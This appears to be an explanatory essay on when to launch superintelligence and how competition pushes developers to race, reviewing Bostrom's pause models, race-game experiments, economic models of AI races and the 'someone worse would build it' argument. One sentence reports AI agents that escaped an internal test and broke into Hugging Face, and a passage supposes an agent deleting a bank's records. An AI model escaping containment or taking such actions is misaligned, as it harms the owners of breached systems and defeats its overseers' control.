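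In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until it is ready. If developers then pause, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years and 2 percent after that. The first 16 months of the pause would cut the risk almost in half. At 5 percent a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years. The best pause in this scenario lasts about 16 months if today's risk is 50 percent and about nine months if it is 20 percent.

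If people could also shorten the five years of development, doing so would improve the outcome in the model. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to skip those years and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For a similar reason, Amodei favoured slowing down in 2026 but not in 2023.

Safety tests can make a pause more useful. In a version of the model where nobody knows the starting risk, Bostrom adds tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results allow an earlier launch. He stresses that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

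The advice to hurry and then pause has two weaknesses. Bostrom chose the rates of progress himself, and if the late burst of progress is smaller than he assumes, hurrying towards it gains much less. Also, in his model a catastrophe can happen only at launch, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. Suppose a 16-month pause would reduce the risk at launch from 20 percent to about 10.5 percent, but keeping the finished system inside the company carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each month. The total risk would then be about 17 percent, and the pause would lose most of its benefit. A late pause therefore needs strong containment, which a developer in a hurry may not have built.

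### What people would do with the extra time

Bostrom's results depend heavily on the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. If that rate is zero, his basic model recommends launching immediately even when the risk is 95 percent, because waiting would only add deaths. On this model, the less anyone knows about making superintelligence safe, the weaker the case for waiting becomes. People who want to slow down therefore need to explain what they would do with the time.

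Faster safety research is also much better than a longer wait. In the earlier example, where a starting risk of 50 percent falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, the risk at launch is about 19 percent, and average life expectancy is about 910 years. If extra researchers and computing power made the risk fall by 50 percent a year, the best delay would be 3.9 years, the risk at launch would be about 3 percent, and life expectancy would be about 1,230 years. The Food and Drug Administration saw a similar effect when it hired more reviewers. Money for safety research can make a launch earlier and safer, so a developer that says delay is too harmful should first show that it can't speed up the research.

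A delay can also be wasted, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Companies might spend the time on paperwork that doesn't reduce the danger, or the work might move to military programmes that outsiders can't see. If a pause comes too early to achieve much, people may refuse a later one that would have helped. Chips and algorithms might keep improving throughout, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends and people have no chance to adapt to the stages in between. A pause could also become permanent. How long one developer can wait depends partly on how far behind its rivals are.

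These are good objections to a pause without a plan. A developer can answer many of them by deciding beforehand what it will do during the delay and what result would end it. It might hold a model back until a second team has failed to break its containment, or until researchers can find faults that others have planted in it. It could also record how many serious faults it removes each month, as a rough measure of progress. If the work stopped reducing the number of faults, more months of it would not help much, and the developer would need a different method.

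Some of the most useful work during a delay would happen outside the AI developer. Banks could change how they verify customers, and software companies could fix weaknesses that a new AI model had found. Bostrom's model represents all of this work with a single rate, but the people doing it need to know that the delay is coming and how long it will last.

### Whether future generations count

Bostrom bases his calculations on a person-affecting view, in which the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever is decided. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, and the loss of everyone who might have lived later does not make it worse. On an impersonal view, those possible lives also count.

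Many readers objected to this restriction. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim hope of immortality. Another, Jan Kulveit, objected that besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of humanity should have to consent before anyone takes such a risk.

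Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, and called it a possible "component in a more plausible complex view". He accepts that love for children favours a later launch, but notes that love for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He left the wish for humanity to continue to a separate analysis, which he hasn't written and says he may never write. His defence of studying one view at a time is reasonable, and the paper is open about its limits. But that one view isn't enough to justify the comparison with surgery. Unlike a failed operation on a patient who agreed to it, a failed launch would also kill people who refused and prevent anyone from living after them.

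Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of the population expected to die. One reader took this literally and supposed that 97 percent of people died at launch and the other 3 percent each gained 1,400 years. The average would then be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now, so by the test of average life expectancy it would be right to kill 97 percent of humanity to extend the lives of the rest. The reader added that a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because killing 97 percent of people would leave survivors who could have children.

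Bostrom answered that the simple calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. His later versions give less weight to very long lives. He also thinks that deliberately killing a random group may differ morally from letting a technology advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. These replies explain why someone might reject the mass killing, but they don't show that average life expectancy is a good guide to what is right. Anyone who rejects the mass killing because the outcomes are unequal or because killing is wrong has to ask whether similar reasons count against a launch that would probably kill people who never agreed to it. The objection has less force when the risk is small, because far fewer people could expect to lose.

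The answer changes even if people adopt the impersonal view only in part. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6. Most people probably care about the future at least this much, though one participant disputed this, citing falling birth rates and surveys in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

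Bostrom himself made the case for the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Galaxies last for billions of years, and humanity could one day settle many of them. If humanity has a billion years ahead, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of them. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains about as much, so even a delay that long would be worthwhile if it achieved that reduction. One difficulty is that the argument gives so much weight to people who may never exist that everyone alive today hardly counts. Delays of a few decades would be trivial by this standard, even if billions of people died of old age in the meantime.

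Changing one number in the earlier formula makes it favour waiting over haste. On the person-affecting view, waiting is dangerous because people die, at a rate of 2.5 percent a year. On the impersonal view, those deaths matter much less than the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause while it waits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this background risk with the risk of launching. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes about 29 years, instead of eight months. If the background risk were 1 percent a year, the best wait would be about eight years. Someone who takes the impersonal view can therefore still favour speed, but only if they believe the world is very dangerous without superintelligence.

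### Wealth, medicine and the case for speed

Most of the benefits that companies promise from AI are economic, and wealth justifies much less risk than longer life does. In the basic example in economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual chance of extinction. A planner decides how long to use it before switching it off for good. As people get richer, another rise in income adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying.

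The planner's decision depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner uses AI for 40 years and accepts a one in three chance that everyone dies. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. However, if AI also reduces mortality, the planner accepts a much larger risk even when the benefit of extra income shrinks quickly, because the benefit of longer life doesn't shrink in the same way.

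The best argument for speed is that superintelligence could bring better medicine sooner, so its strength depends on whether people need superintelligence to get that medicine. Readers complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely other research is to extend life. He agreed that better treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait, but thinks progress has been slow and hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If such treatments raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 to 80 years, the risk at which his basic model recommends a launch would fall from 19 percent to 10. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay would then grow from eight months to about six and a half years. A developer that uses its current models to help find such treatments therefore saves lives and reduces the harm of waiting.

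## How competition pushes developers to go faster

Bostrom's estimates of the best delay assume that one decision-maker chooses for everyone. In practice, several companies choose separately, and each may go faster than it would like because it expects its rivals to do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turns this problem into a two-player game in which each player runs a company. In every round, both players choose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. The table shows what a player earns from that round.

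| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Unsafe development earns a company more whatever its rival does, and moves it forward 1.5 steps, compared with one for safe development. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins 100 units, and if the two tie, each gets 50.

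At the end, a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose unsafe half the time has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Tied players face the same risk, but a loser doesn't.

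Judging by the table alone, two reckless players earn 2.0 each per round, while two careful ones earn 1.0 each. The risk of a setback can reverse this. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose unsafe would earn 68 each if there were no risk, but they can expect only 27 each if the maximum setback risk is 60 percent. Both players do better if both are careful whenever that maximum is above about 13 percent.

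Even then, one player can easily take advantage of the other. Someone who chooses unsafe in the first round and safe in the other eight finishes half a step ahead of a careful rival and wins the whole prize. If the maximum risk of a setback is 60 percent, this player's risk is under 7 percent, and they can expect about 103 units instead of 59, while the careful rival gets less than nine.

### What people did in the race game

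Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to play for real money, at £2 per 100 units. Of these, 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. On average, participants chose the unsafe option 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent.

Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no real difference. Each player also chose among gambles of varying risk, and those choices did not predict who would be reckless in the race.

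The rival's behaviour was a better predictor of a player's choice. After a rival chose unsafe, the odds that the player would choose unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high as after a rival chose safe.

The study takes its title from the finding that players who had fallen behind also took more risk, but the evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. In the fullest analyses, being behind went with more unsafe play after rounds in which both players had chosen safe, but the result was statistically significant in one version and not in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, being behind went with less unsafe play, if anything. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them. Because every player had a rival, the results can't show how much less risk people would take without one.

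A setback in this game hurts only the player who took the risk, but an AI catastrophe could also ruin the developers that lost the race. Most economic theory about AI races deals with that harder case.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

The theory goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016. In the model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of avoiding disaster. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the AI. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

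Suppose one team has a capability of 0.5 and the other 0.4. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and only the team with the higher score gets anything. If both choose a safety level of 0.3, the stronger team wins by 0.2 to 0.1. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting its safety to 0.15, the stronger team cuts in reply, and this continues until the weaker team's safety reaches zero. The stronger team can then still win with a safety level just under 0.1, the size of its capability lead. If safety is the probability of avoiding disaster, the race has about a 90% chance of ending in disaster.

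*Racing to the precipice* reports that extra teams can increase the danger, as can enmity, which is how much each team minds another winning. The weaker team in the example would stop cutting safety sooner if it shared in the benefits of a safe victory by its rival. More information about rivals also increases the danger in this model, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety will put it ahead.

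*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms must divide limited money and computing power between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and making it safer. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. When more firms share the industry's resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do this "because other firms are racing."

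Racing to build AGI can be rational even for a developer that expects to lose money by winning. Suppose the first developer to build AGI gains $30 billion if all goes well, but there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every developer $100 billion, whoever caused it. The winner can expect 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 100, a loss of $22 billion. A developer that stays out while a rival builds AGI can expect to lose $40 billion. Both would be better off if nobody built it, but if somebody will, a developer can expect to lose $18 billion less by winning than by staying out.

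That $18 billion stays the same however large the catastrophe is, because the catastrophe costs the winner and the loser equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a shared disaster doesn't deter racing, no matter how bad it is.

This reasoning assumes that one developer staying out would not reduce the danger. If staying out lowered the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 20 percent, the developer that stayed out could expect to lose $20 billion, slightly less than the winner's expected loss of $22 billion. A larger catastrophe would then strengthen the case for staying out. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much one developer's choice affects the total risk.

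### Gan's estimate of how much competition speeds things up

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify that effect. His model follows three developers from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research into stronger models. Five percent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a valuable business, and one also wins commercial leadership. The earlier a developer reaches the end point, the better its chance of winning.

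If one of these developers takes a month longer, its expected payoff falls by 0.25 percent because its profits arrive later, and by another 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75 percent. The developer's caution protects all three companies, but it counts only its own third of the benefit. It would therefore accept the delay only if its caution were worth three times that loss to the industry, or about 8.3 percent.

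The hazard externality is the danger that a developer's speed creates for others, which the developer ignores when deciding how fast to go. In the model, the others are just its two rivals, who bear two-thirds of the harm. Real developers also endanger people outside the industry, so they can ignore much more than two-thirds.

A common rule limits the speed of every developer at once. If all three slow down together, none falls behind, and the limit is chosen with the danger to everyone in the group in mind. An extra month is then worth taking if it reduces cumulative hazard, the total of each month's danger, by just 0.25 percent. Gan compares the race to development under this rule, and to two imaginary races that each lack one of the pressures to hurry.

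| What sets the pace | Computing power for research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| A race in which each counts the harm to its rivals | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| A race in which a head start wins nothing | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The common rule almost stops research, but the time increases less than fourfold because computing power keeps doubling every six months. It is easier to imagine governments adopting a rule that allows only a year's delay, but under that rule almost half of the developers' futures end in catastrophe.

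How much of the risk Gan attributes to the contest for the prize depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 percent to 12, while making developers count the harm to their rivals first lowers it to 33. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the harm gives three times too much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the contest's share is 44 percent, and the uncounted harm to rivals, or hazard externality, matters more.

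### What one developer's restraint achieves

If only one of Gan's three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. This 18-point reduction is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves.

An 18-point drop is still a large benefit from one company's decision, but most of it comes from the model's assumption that each developer creates a third of the danger. When one nearly stops, most of its third disappears. If the rivals had carried on at full speed, the risk under Gan's formulas would be about 61 percent, so their slowing down accounts for only about four points of the drop. In reality, customers and researchers might move to the faster companies, which would shift some of the danger there instead of removing it.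 Restraint can also backfire if the prize is small compared with the rest of the business, because rivals then respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

More safety work lowers the risk less when developers are racing. If every developer has to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, racing developers put all the rest into research and leave nothing for customers, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk is 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets up safety audits but no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

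Publishing research could work better, because if every developer released its findings immediately, none could get ahead. Gan finds that they would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read what they released. Gan's model covers only the danger that people lose control of AI, so this result doesn't account for criminals using the published methods.

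### How much of Gan's result is assumption

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, supplied several of Gan's inputs. Its worked example has three companies, 18 months at full speed, a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and a strict safety regime that lowers the risk to 40 percent. Gan adds his own assumptions, including that the prize makes up half of the industry's value.

He also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and then works out how much a head start must matter for them to choose this. The model therefore assumes the speed of the race rather than predicting it, but it does show that wanting profits sooner and ignoring harm to rivals aren't enough to explain a race that fast if the danger is as high as 75 percent. His answer for the head start is at least believable. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level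 with each other would win the prize 55 percent of the time, instead of a third of the time.

Sometimes no level of research spending is a developer's best response to rivals who spend the same. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, for example, developers who expect their rivals to spend half of their computing power on research would do better to spend either much more or almost nothing. But with the original value of a head start, developers still race when the period lasts nine or twelve months, putting 95 percent of their computing power into research.

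The model also doesn't fit if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. Developers would then go faster than Gan assumes even without a prize, because they want profits sooner and count only a third of the danger. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk of catastrophe. Gan's risk is higher partly because it applies only to a rapid takeoff, but someone who thinks such a takeoff carries a 10 percent risk can't use his figures to estimate how much the contest matters.

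Like Bostrom's, his results depend on safety research making progress. Without that progress, developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### Whether more rivals make it worse

In Gan's main model, the risk is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra firms make the race more dangerous.

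Polborn (2025), who later worked on that paper, had found the opposite in a model he introduces with the example of the American and German nuclear programmes of 1942. In the model, a second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. All the players end up equally active, and the levels of activity that can last depend only on the most reckless player. If he is right, breaking up a two-company race might do some good, but replacing the most reckless company's management might do more.

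In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race game in groups of three to five. Adding players had no consistent effect. The models often lost track of the game or miscalculated their payoffs, so the result is little help in predicting what companies would do.

### Restraint between rivals who can respond

In Gan's model, developers choose one level of research and stick to it, but real companies can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment.

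In their model, safety improves at a steady rate that neither firm controls, and more slowly than a firm can develop at full speed. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay within what safety measures can handle. Once either firm exceeds that level, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

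This example uses the proportions from one of Fudenberg and Koh's, read as percentages a year. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 2 percent and lowers its rival's by 1 percent. Both firms discount future profits at 3 percent, and safety improves half as fast as a firm can develop. Each firm's profit grows by 1 percent a year if both race, and by 0.5 percent if both pace themselves by moving only as fast as safety does.

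The value of such a business, in years of today's profit, is 1 divided by the discount rate minus growth plus the hazard. Pacing together has no hazard, so it is worth

1 / (0.03 − 0.005) = 40 years of profit.

For racing, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would reduce the firm's value as much as the actual, changing one. If it is 0.9 percent a year, racing together is worth

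1 / (0.03 − 0.01 + 0.009) ≈ 34.5 years of profit.

Pacing together is worth more than racing together whenever the effective hazard exceeds the extra growth from racing, which here is 0.5 percent a year. But firms may still race above that threshold. If a firm's rival never slows down, pacing cuts the firm's profit growth from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, while the rival does the same damage as before. The firm will therefore keep racing unless the effective hazard is above 1 percent.

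| Effective hazard a year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 40 years of profit | 43.5 years | Only racing |
| 0.9% | 40 years | 34.5 years | Both |
| 1.2% | 40 years | 31.3 years | Only pacing |

Here "stable" means that neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour while the other's plan stays the same. When the danger is low, either firm gains by abandoning joint restraint. When the danger is high, even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while. At intermediate levels of danger, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, and two firms that would both prefer restraint can still end up racing.

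A firm that is slightly ahead might be able to get both firms to slow down by going first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader's business is worth 34.5 years of profit if it races at once. If it slows down and the rival catches up and keeps racing, it is worth 34.0. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, their formulas give about 37. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that the rival will follow. This result is encouraging, but it applies only to firms that start close together and within the limits of safety.

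In a fast-growing industry, the danger must also be much higher before firms benefit from restraining themselves. If racing adds 50 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth instead of half a point, pacing together is worth more only when the effective hazard is above 0.5 a year, which means a 39 percent chance of disaster within 12 months. The model counts only the firms' lost profits, so they can have good commercial reasons to run risks that almost everyone else would consider intolerable.

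### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

The firms in this example see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which each firm sees its rival's capabilities only after a delay, for example because a company uses a model internally for months before releasing it. A firm can then break an understanding without its rival noticing. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, the first firm has a lead it can keep. A longer delay makes that lead larger and the temptation to cheat stronger.

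Secrecy matters only when the danger is at an intermediate level, where firms will keep to a shared slower pace only if they can discover a rival's racing within a certain time. At lower levels of danger, joint pacing isn't worthwhile, so openness doesn't help, and at higher levels a firm wouldn't want to race even in secret.

That limit is shorter when everything moves faster. In the example with percentages, if the hazard stays at 0.9 percent whenever a firm is beyond the limits of safety, the limit is about 61 years, so secrecy hardly matters. If every rate were 100 times as large, including the discount rate, the limit would be about seven months. In a fast race, the ordinary gap between internal use and release could therefore come close to it.

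Outside evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR as an example. They could also catch dangers that arise during internal use, which Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out.

Starting late also makes restraint harder. If capabilities already exceed what safety measures can handle, the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. With the same constant hazard, two equally advanced firms would rather race on than wait more than about 12 years in the slower example, or about six weeks in the faster one.

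### Why the models disagree

Whether self-interest can slow a race depends heavily on what each model allows developers to do.

| Model | Can developers respond to each other? | Can self-interest slow the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No, each team chooses once | Partly, if one team has a large lead |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Only if one firm commits itself first | Sometimes |
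| Gan | No, each keeps to one level of research | Not nearly enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, at any time | Yes, if the danger is high enough |

Rivals' ability to respond makes the biggest difference. In Gan's model, a developer that breaks a pledge to go slowly gains an advantage, and its rivals cannot respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know that breaking their understanding could start a race that leaves both worse off. Gan acknowledges that his results could change if developers could react to visible leads.

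In Gan's model, developers compete for a prize that one of them will win no matter how slowly they all go, so one developer's gain from hurrying is partly another's loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits throughout, and both profit when they advance together. These firms can also avoid danger entirely by staying within safe limits, while Gan's developers face some danger at any speed.

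These assumptions also explain the disagreement over openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so a team that knows more about a rival can better judge how much safety to give up to win. When rivals can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets them catch cheating early.

AI companies watch each other and earn money along the way, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. But there are more than two of them, some of their progress is hidden, and nobody knows exactly where the limits of safety are. That last problem could be the most serious, because one company may believe its new model is well within those limits while its rival believes it is beyond them. The rival would then conclude that the first company had broken their understanding and start racing, though the first company thought it was keeping to it. Self-interest might therefore sustain restraint once developers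 have agreed on a measure of safety and a way to check it, but it is much less likely to produce either.

Similar reasoning applies to governments. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for a national race usually assumes that another country is already racing or soon will be. The paper argues that even then, racing would often be against a country's own interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

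### When competition rewards care

Most of these models leave out customers, who can make safety profitable. Suppose a bank would lose $50 million if an AI agent deleted its records, and one developer's agent has a 1 percent chance of doing so each year. The bank should be willing to pay up to $500,000 a year more for an otherwise identical agent without that risk. De Havilland's losses after the Comet crashes showed that aircraft makers have a similar incentive.

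This works best when the buyer bears the harm and can tell which product is safer. The bank has no such reason to pay extra for an agent that is less likely to attack somebody else's computers. It would suffer from a global catastrophe too, but its choice of supplier would barely change the odds of one. Competition for customers is therefore likely to reduce faulty code and lost data much more than misuse or loss of control.

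A developer can also gain by committing to caution. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly promises to move more slowly and put more into safety can lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. The promise has to be hard to break, because a rival that doubts it has no reason to slow down. That also gives developers a selfish reason to want regulation, even if they may go as fast as they can without it. Bueno de Mesquita says that calls for rules "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint", according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

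Competition is also less dangerous when being first matters less. If a head start were half as decisive in Gan's model, for example because customers could easily switch to a better AI system that came out later, racing developers would take 29 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 49 percent. Governments could make a head start less decisive by making it easier for customers to move their data and software between suppliers. But it could become more decisive if the first developer to automate its own research pulled further ahead every month. If a head start were twice as decisive, developers would take less than 15 months and the risk would rise to 81 percent.

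## The argument that someone worse would build it anyway

A careful developer racing against rivals can say that holding back would only give the lead to someone less careful. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that abstaining prevents nothing because someone else would do the same thing or worse. Elon Musk, who has often warned about AI, has said that if somebody is going to build AGI, he might as well try to be first, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site.

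The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one developer decides.
2. The outcome will be better with a careful developer at the front than with only careless ones there.
3. A developer can influence the outcome only from the front.
4. A careful developer may therefore build powerful AI, and may build it as fast as it must to stay at the front.

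Anthropic's version is more modest. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have, presents it as "a calculated bet" that holds "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

### A weapons scientist and a chemist called George

Philosophers examined this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do the work, someone else will.

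People also say that their action makes no difference when their own share of a harm is tiny. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit took, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

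The bean story doesn't settle the question of replacement, because if a 101st bandit were waiting to replace anyone who stayed at home, the villagers would lose just as much food. One engineer among thousands at an AI company is mostly in the position of the original bandits, while a company with eager rivals is closer to that of a bandit with a substitute.

Glover thought that people who appeal to replacement often leave out side effects. He wrote that refusals "help to create a climate where social pressures are less" (quoted in *Category Archives*, a collection of quotations). According to *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, he also worried that if everyone learned that the argument is sometimes sound, people would use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. The same notes say he discussed keeping the idea secret as a remedy. It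 is too late to keep it secret in AI, where any developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can use the argument.

Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who judges actions only by their results will tell George to accept, because his family gets an income and the weapons arrive later. Williams disagreed, arguing that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, and that George can't treat his deepest convictions as just one more thing to weigh against what another chemist would do.

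Even if we reject Williams's view, the good results of George taking the job depend on his working more slowly than his replacement would. A developer that has to keep up with its fastest rivals gives up that advantage, so it needs to do some other good to make up for it.

It also matters whether a developer is offering a justification or an excuse, as J. L. Austin distinguished them in 1956. Someone who justifies an action accepts responsibility for it and says it was right in the circumstances, while someone who excuses it admits it was wrong but denies being fully to blame, for instance because of a threat. "Someone worse would have built it" is a justification, and it fails if its premises are false. A company that says "Competition left us no choice" is offering an excuse, and has therefore conceded that it did something wrong.

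### Whether powerful AI is coming regardless

Saying that a technology is coming regardless can mean that somebody will build it eventually, or that it will arrive just as soon whatever one company does. The first claim is much easier to believe, but a developer needs something close to the second to justify its speed. In Gan's model of three racing developers, one company's restraint still removes about a quarter of the danger that a common rule would remove.

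Developers also help make the premise true, because each keeps building partly on the grounds that the others will. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, observes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that each American company claims it alone would deploy the technology morally, a claim that can be true of at most one of them.

Foreign rivals are harder to deal with, because an American developer has less reason to expect a Chinese company to follow its example. But those rivals' capabilities also depend partly on the leading developers. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led an infrastructure team at Anthropic until late summer 2026, argues that the company has sped up Chinese AI development through distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's. To the extent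 that a company speeds up its Chinese rivals, it can't treat their competition as something that would have happened anyway.

The premise can also change. Several American developers now say they want to slow down. Zarkesh reports that OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text and are among the industry's most closely guarded figures. OpenAI did this without any assurance that rivals would do the same. If rivals really are willing to slow down, a developer can no longer assume that they would build whatever it held back from building.

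Fairness then matters too. Glover thought that someone who stops helping to push a car does worse than someone who doesn't vote, because the others have to push harder. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) sets out the reply that failing to do your part can be unfair even if it doesn't add to anyone's burden. While everyone is racing, there is no shared effort to abandon. But if two of three developers slowed down, the third would be taking advantage of them by continuing to race, even if it could show that its speed did no harm.

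### How much better a careful developer has to be

Suppose two developers are competing to build powerful AI, with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe whichever finishes first. A more careful developer then joins them, and the risk is 15 percent if it finishes first. If all three are equally likely to finish first, the average risk falls to (15 + 30 + 30) / 3, or 25 percent, so joining looks worthwhile.

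But a third competitor may make everyone hurry. If the extra haste raises each developer's risk by a fifth, the figures become 18, 36 and 36 percent, and the average is back to 30. The careful developer is still half as risky as each of its rivals, but its presence has not lowered the average risk.

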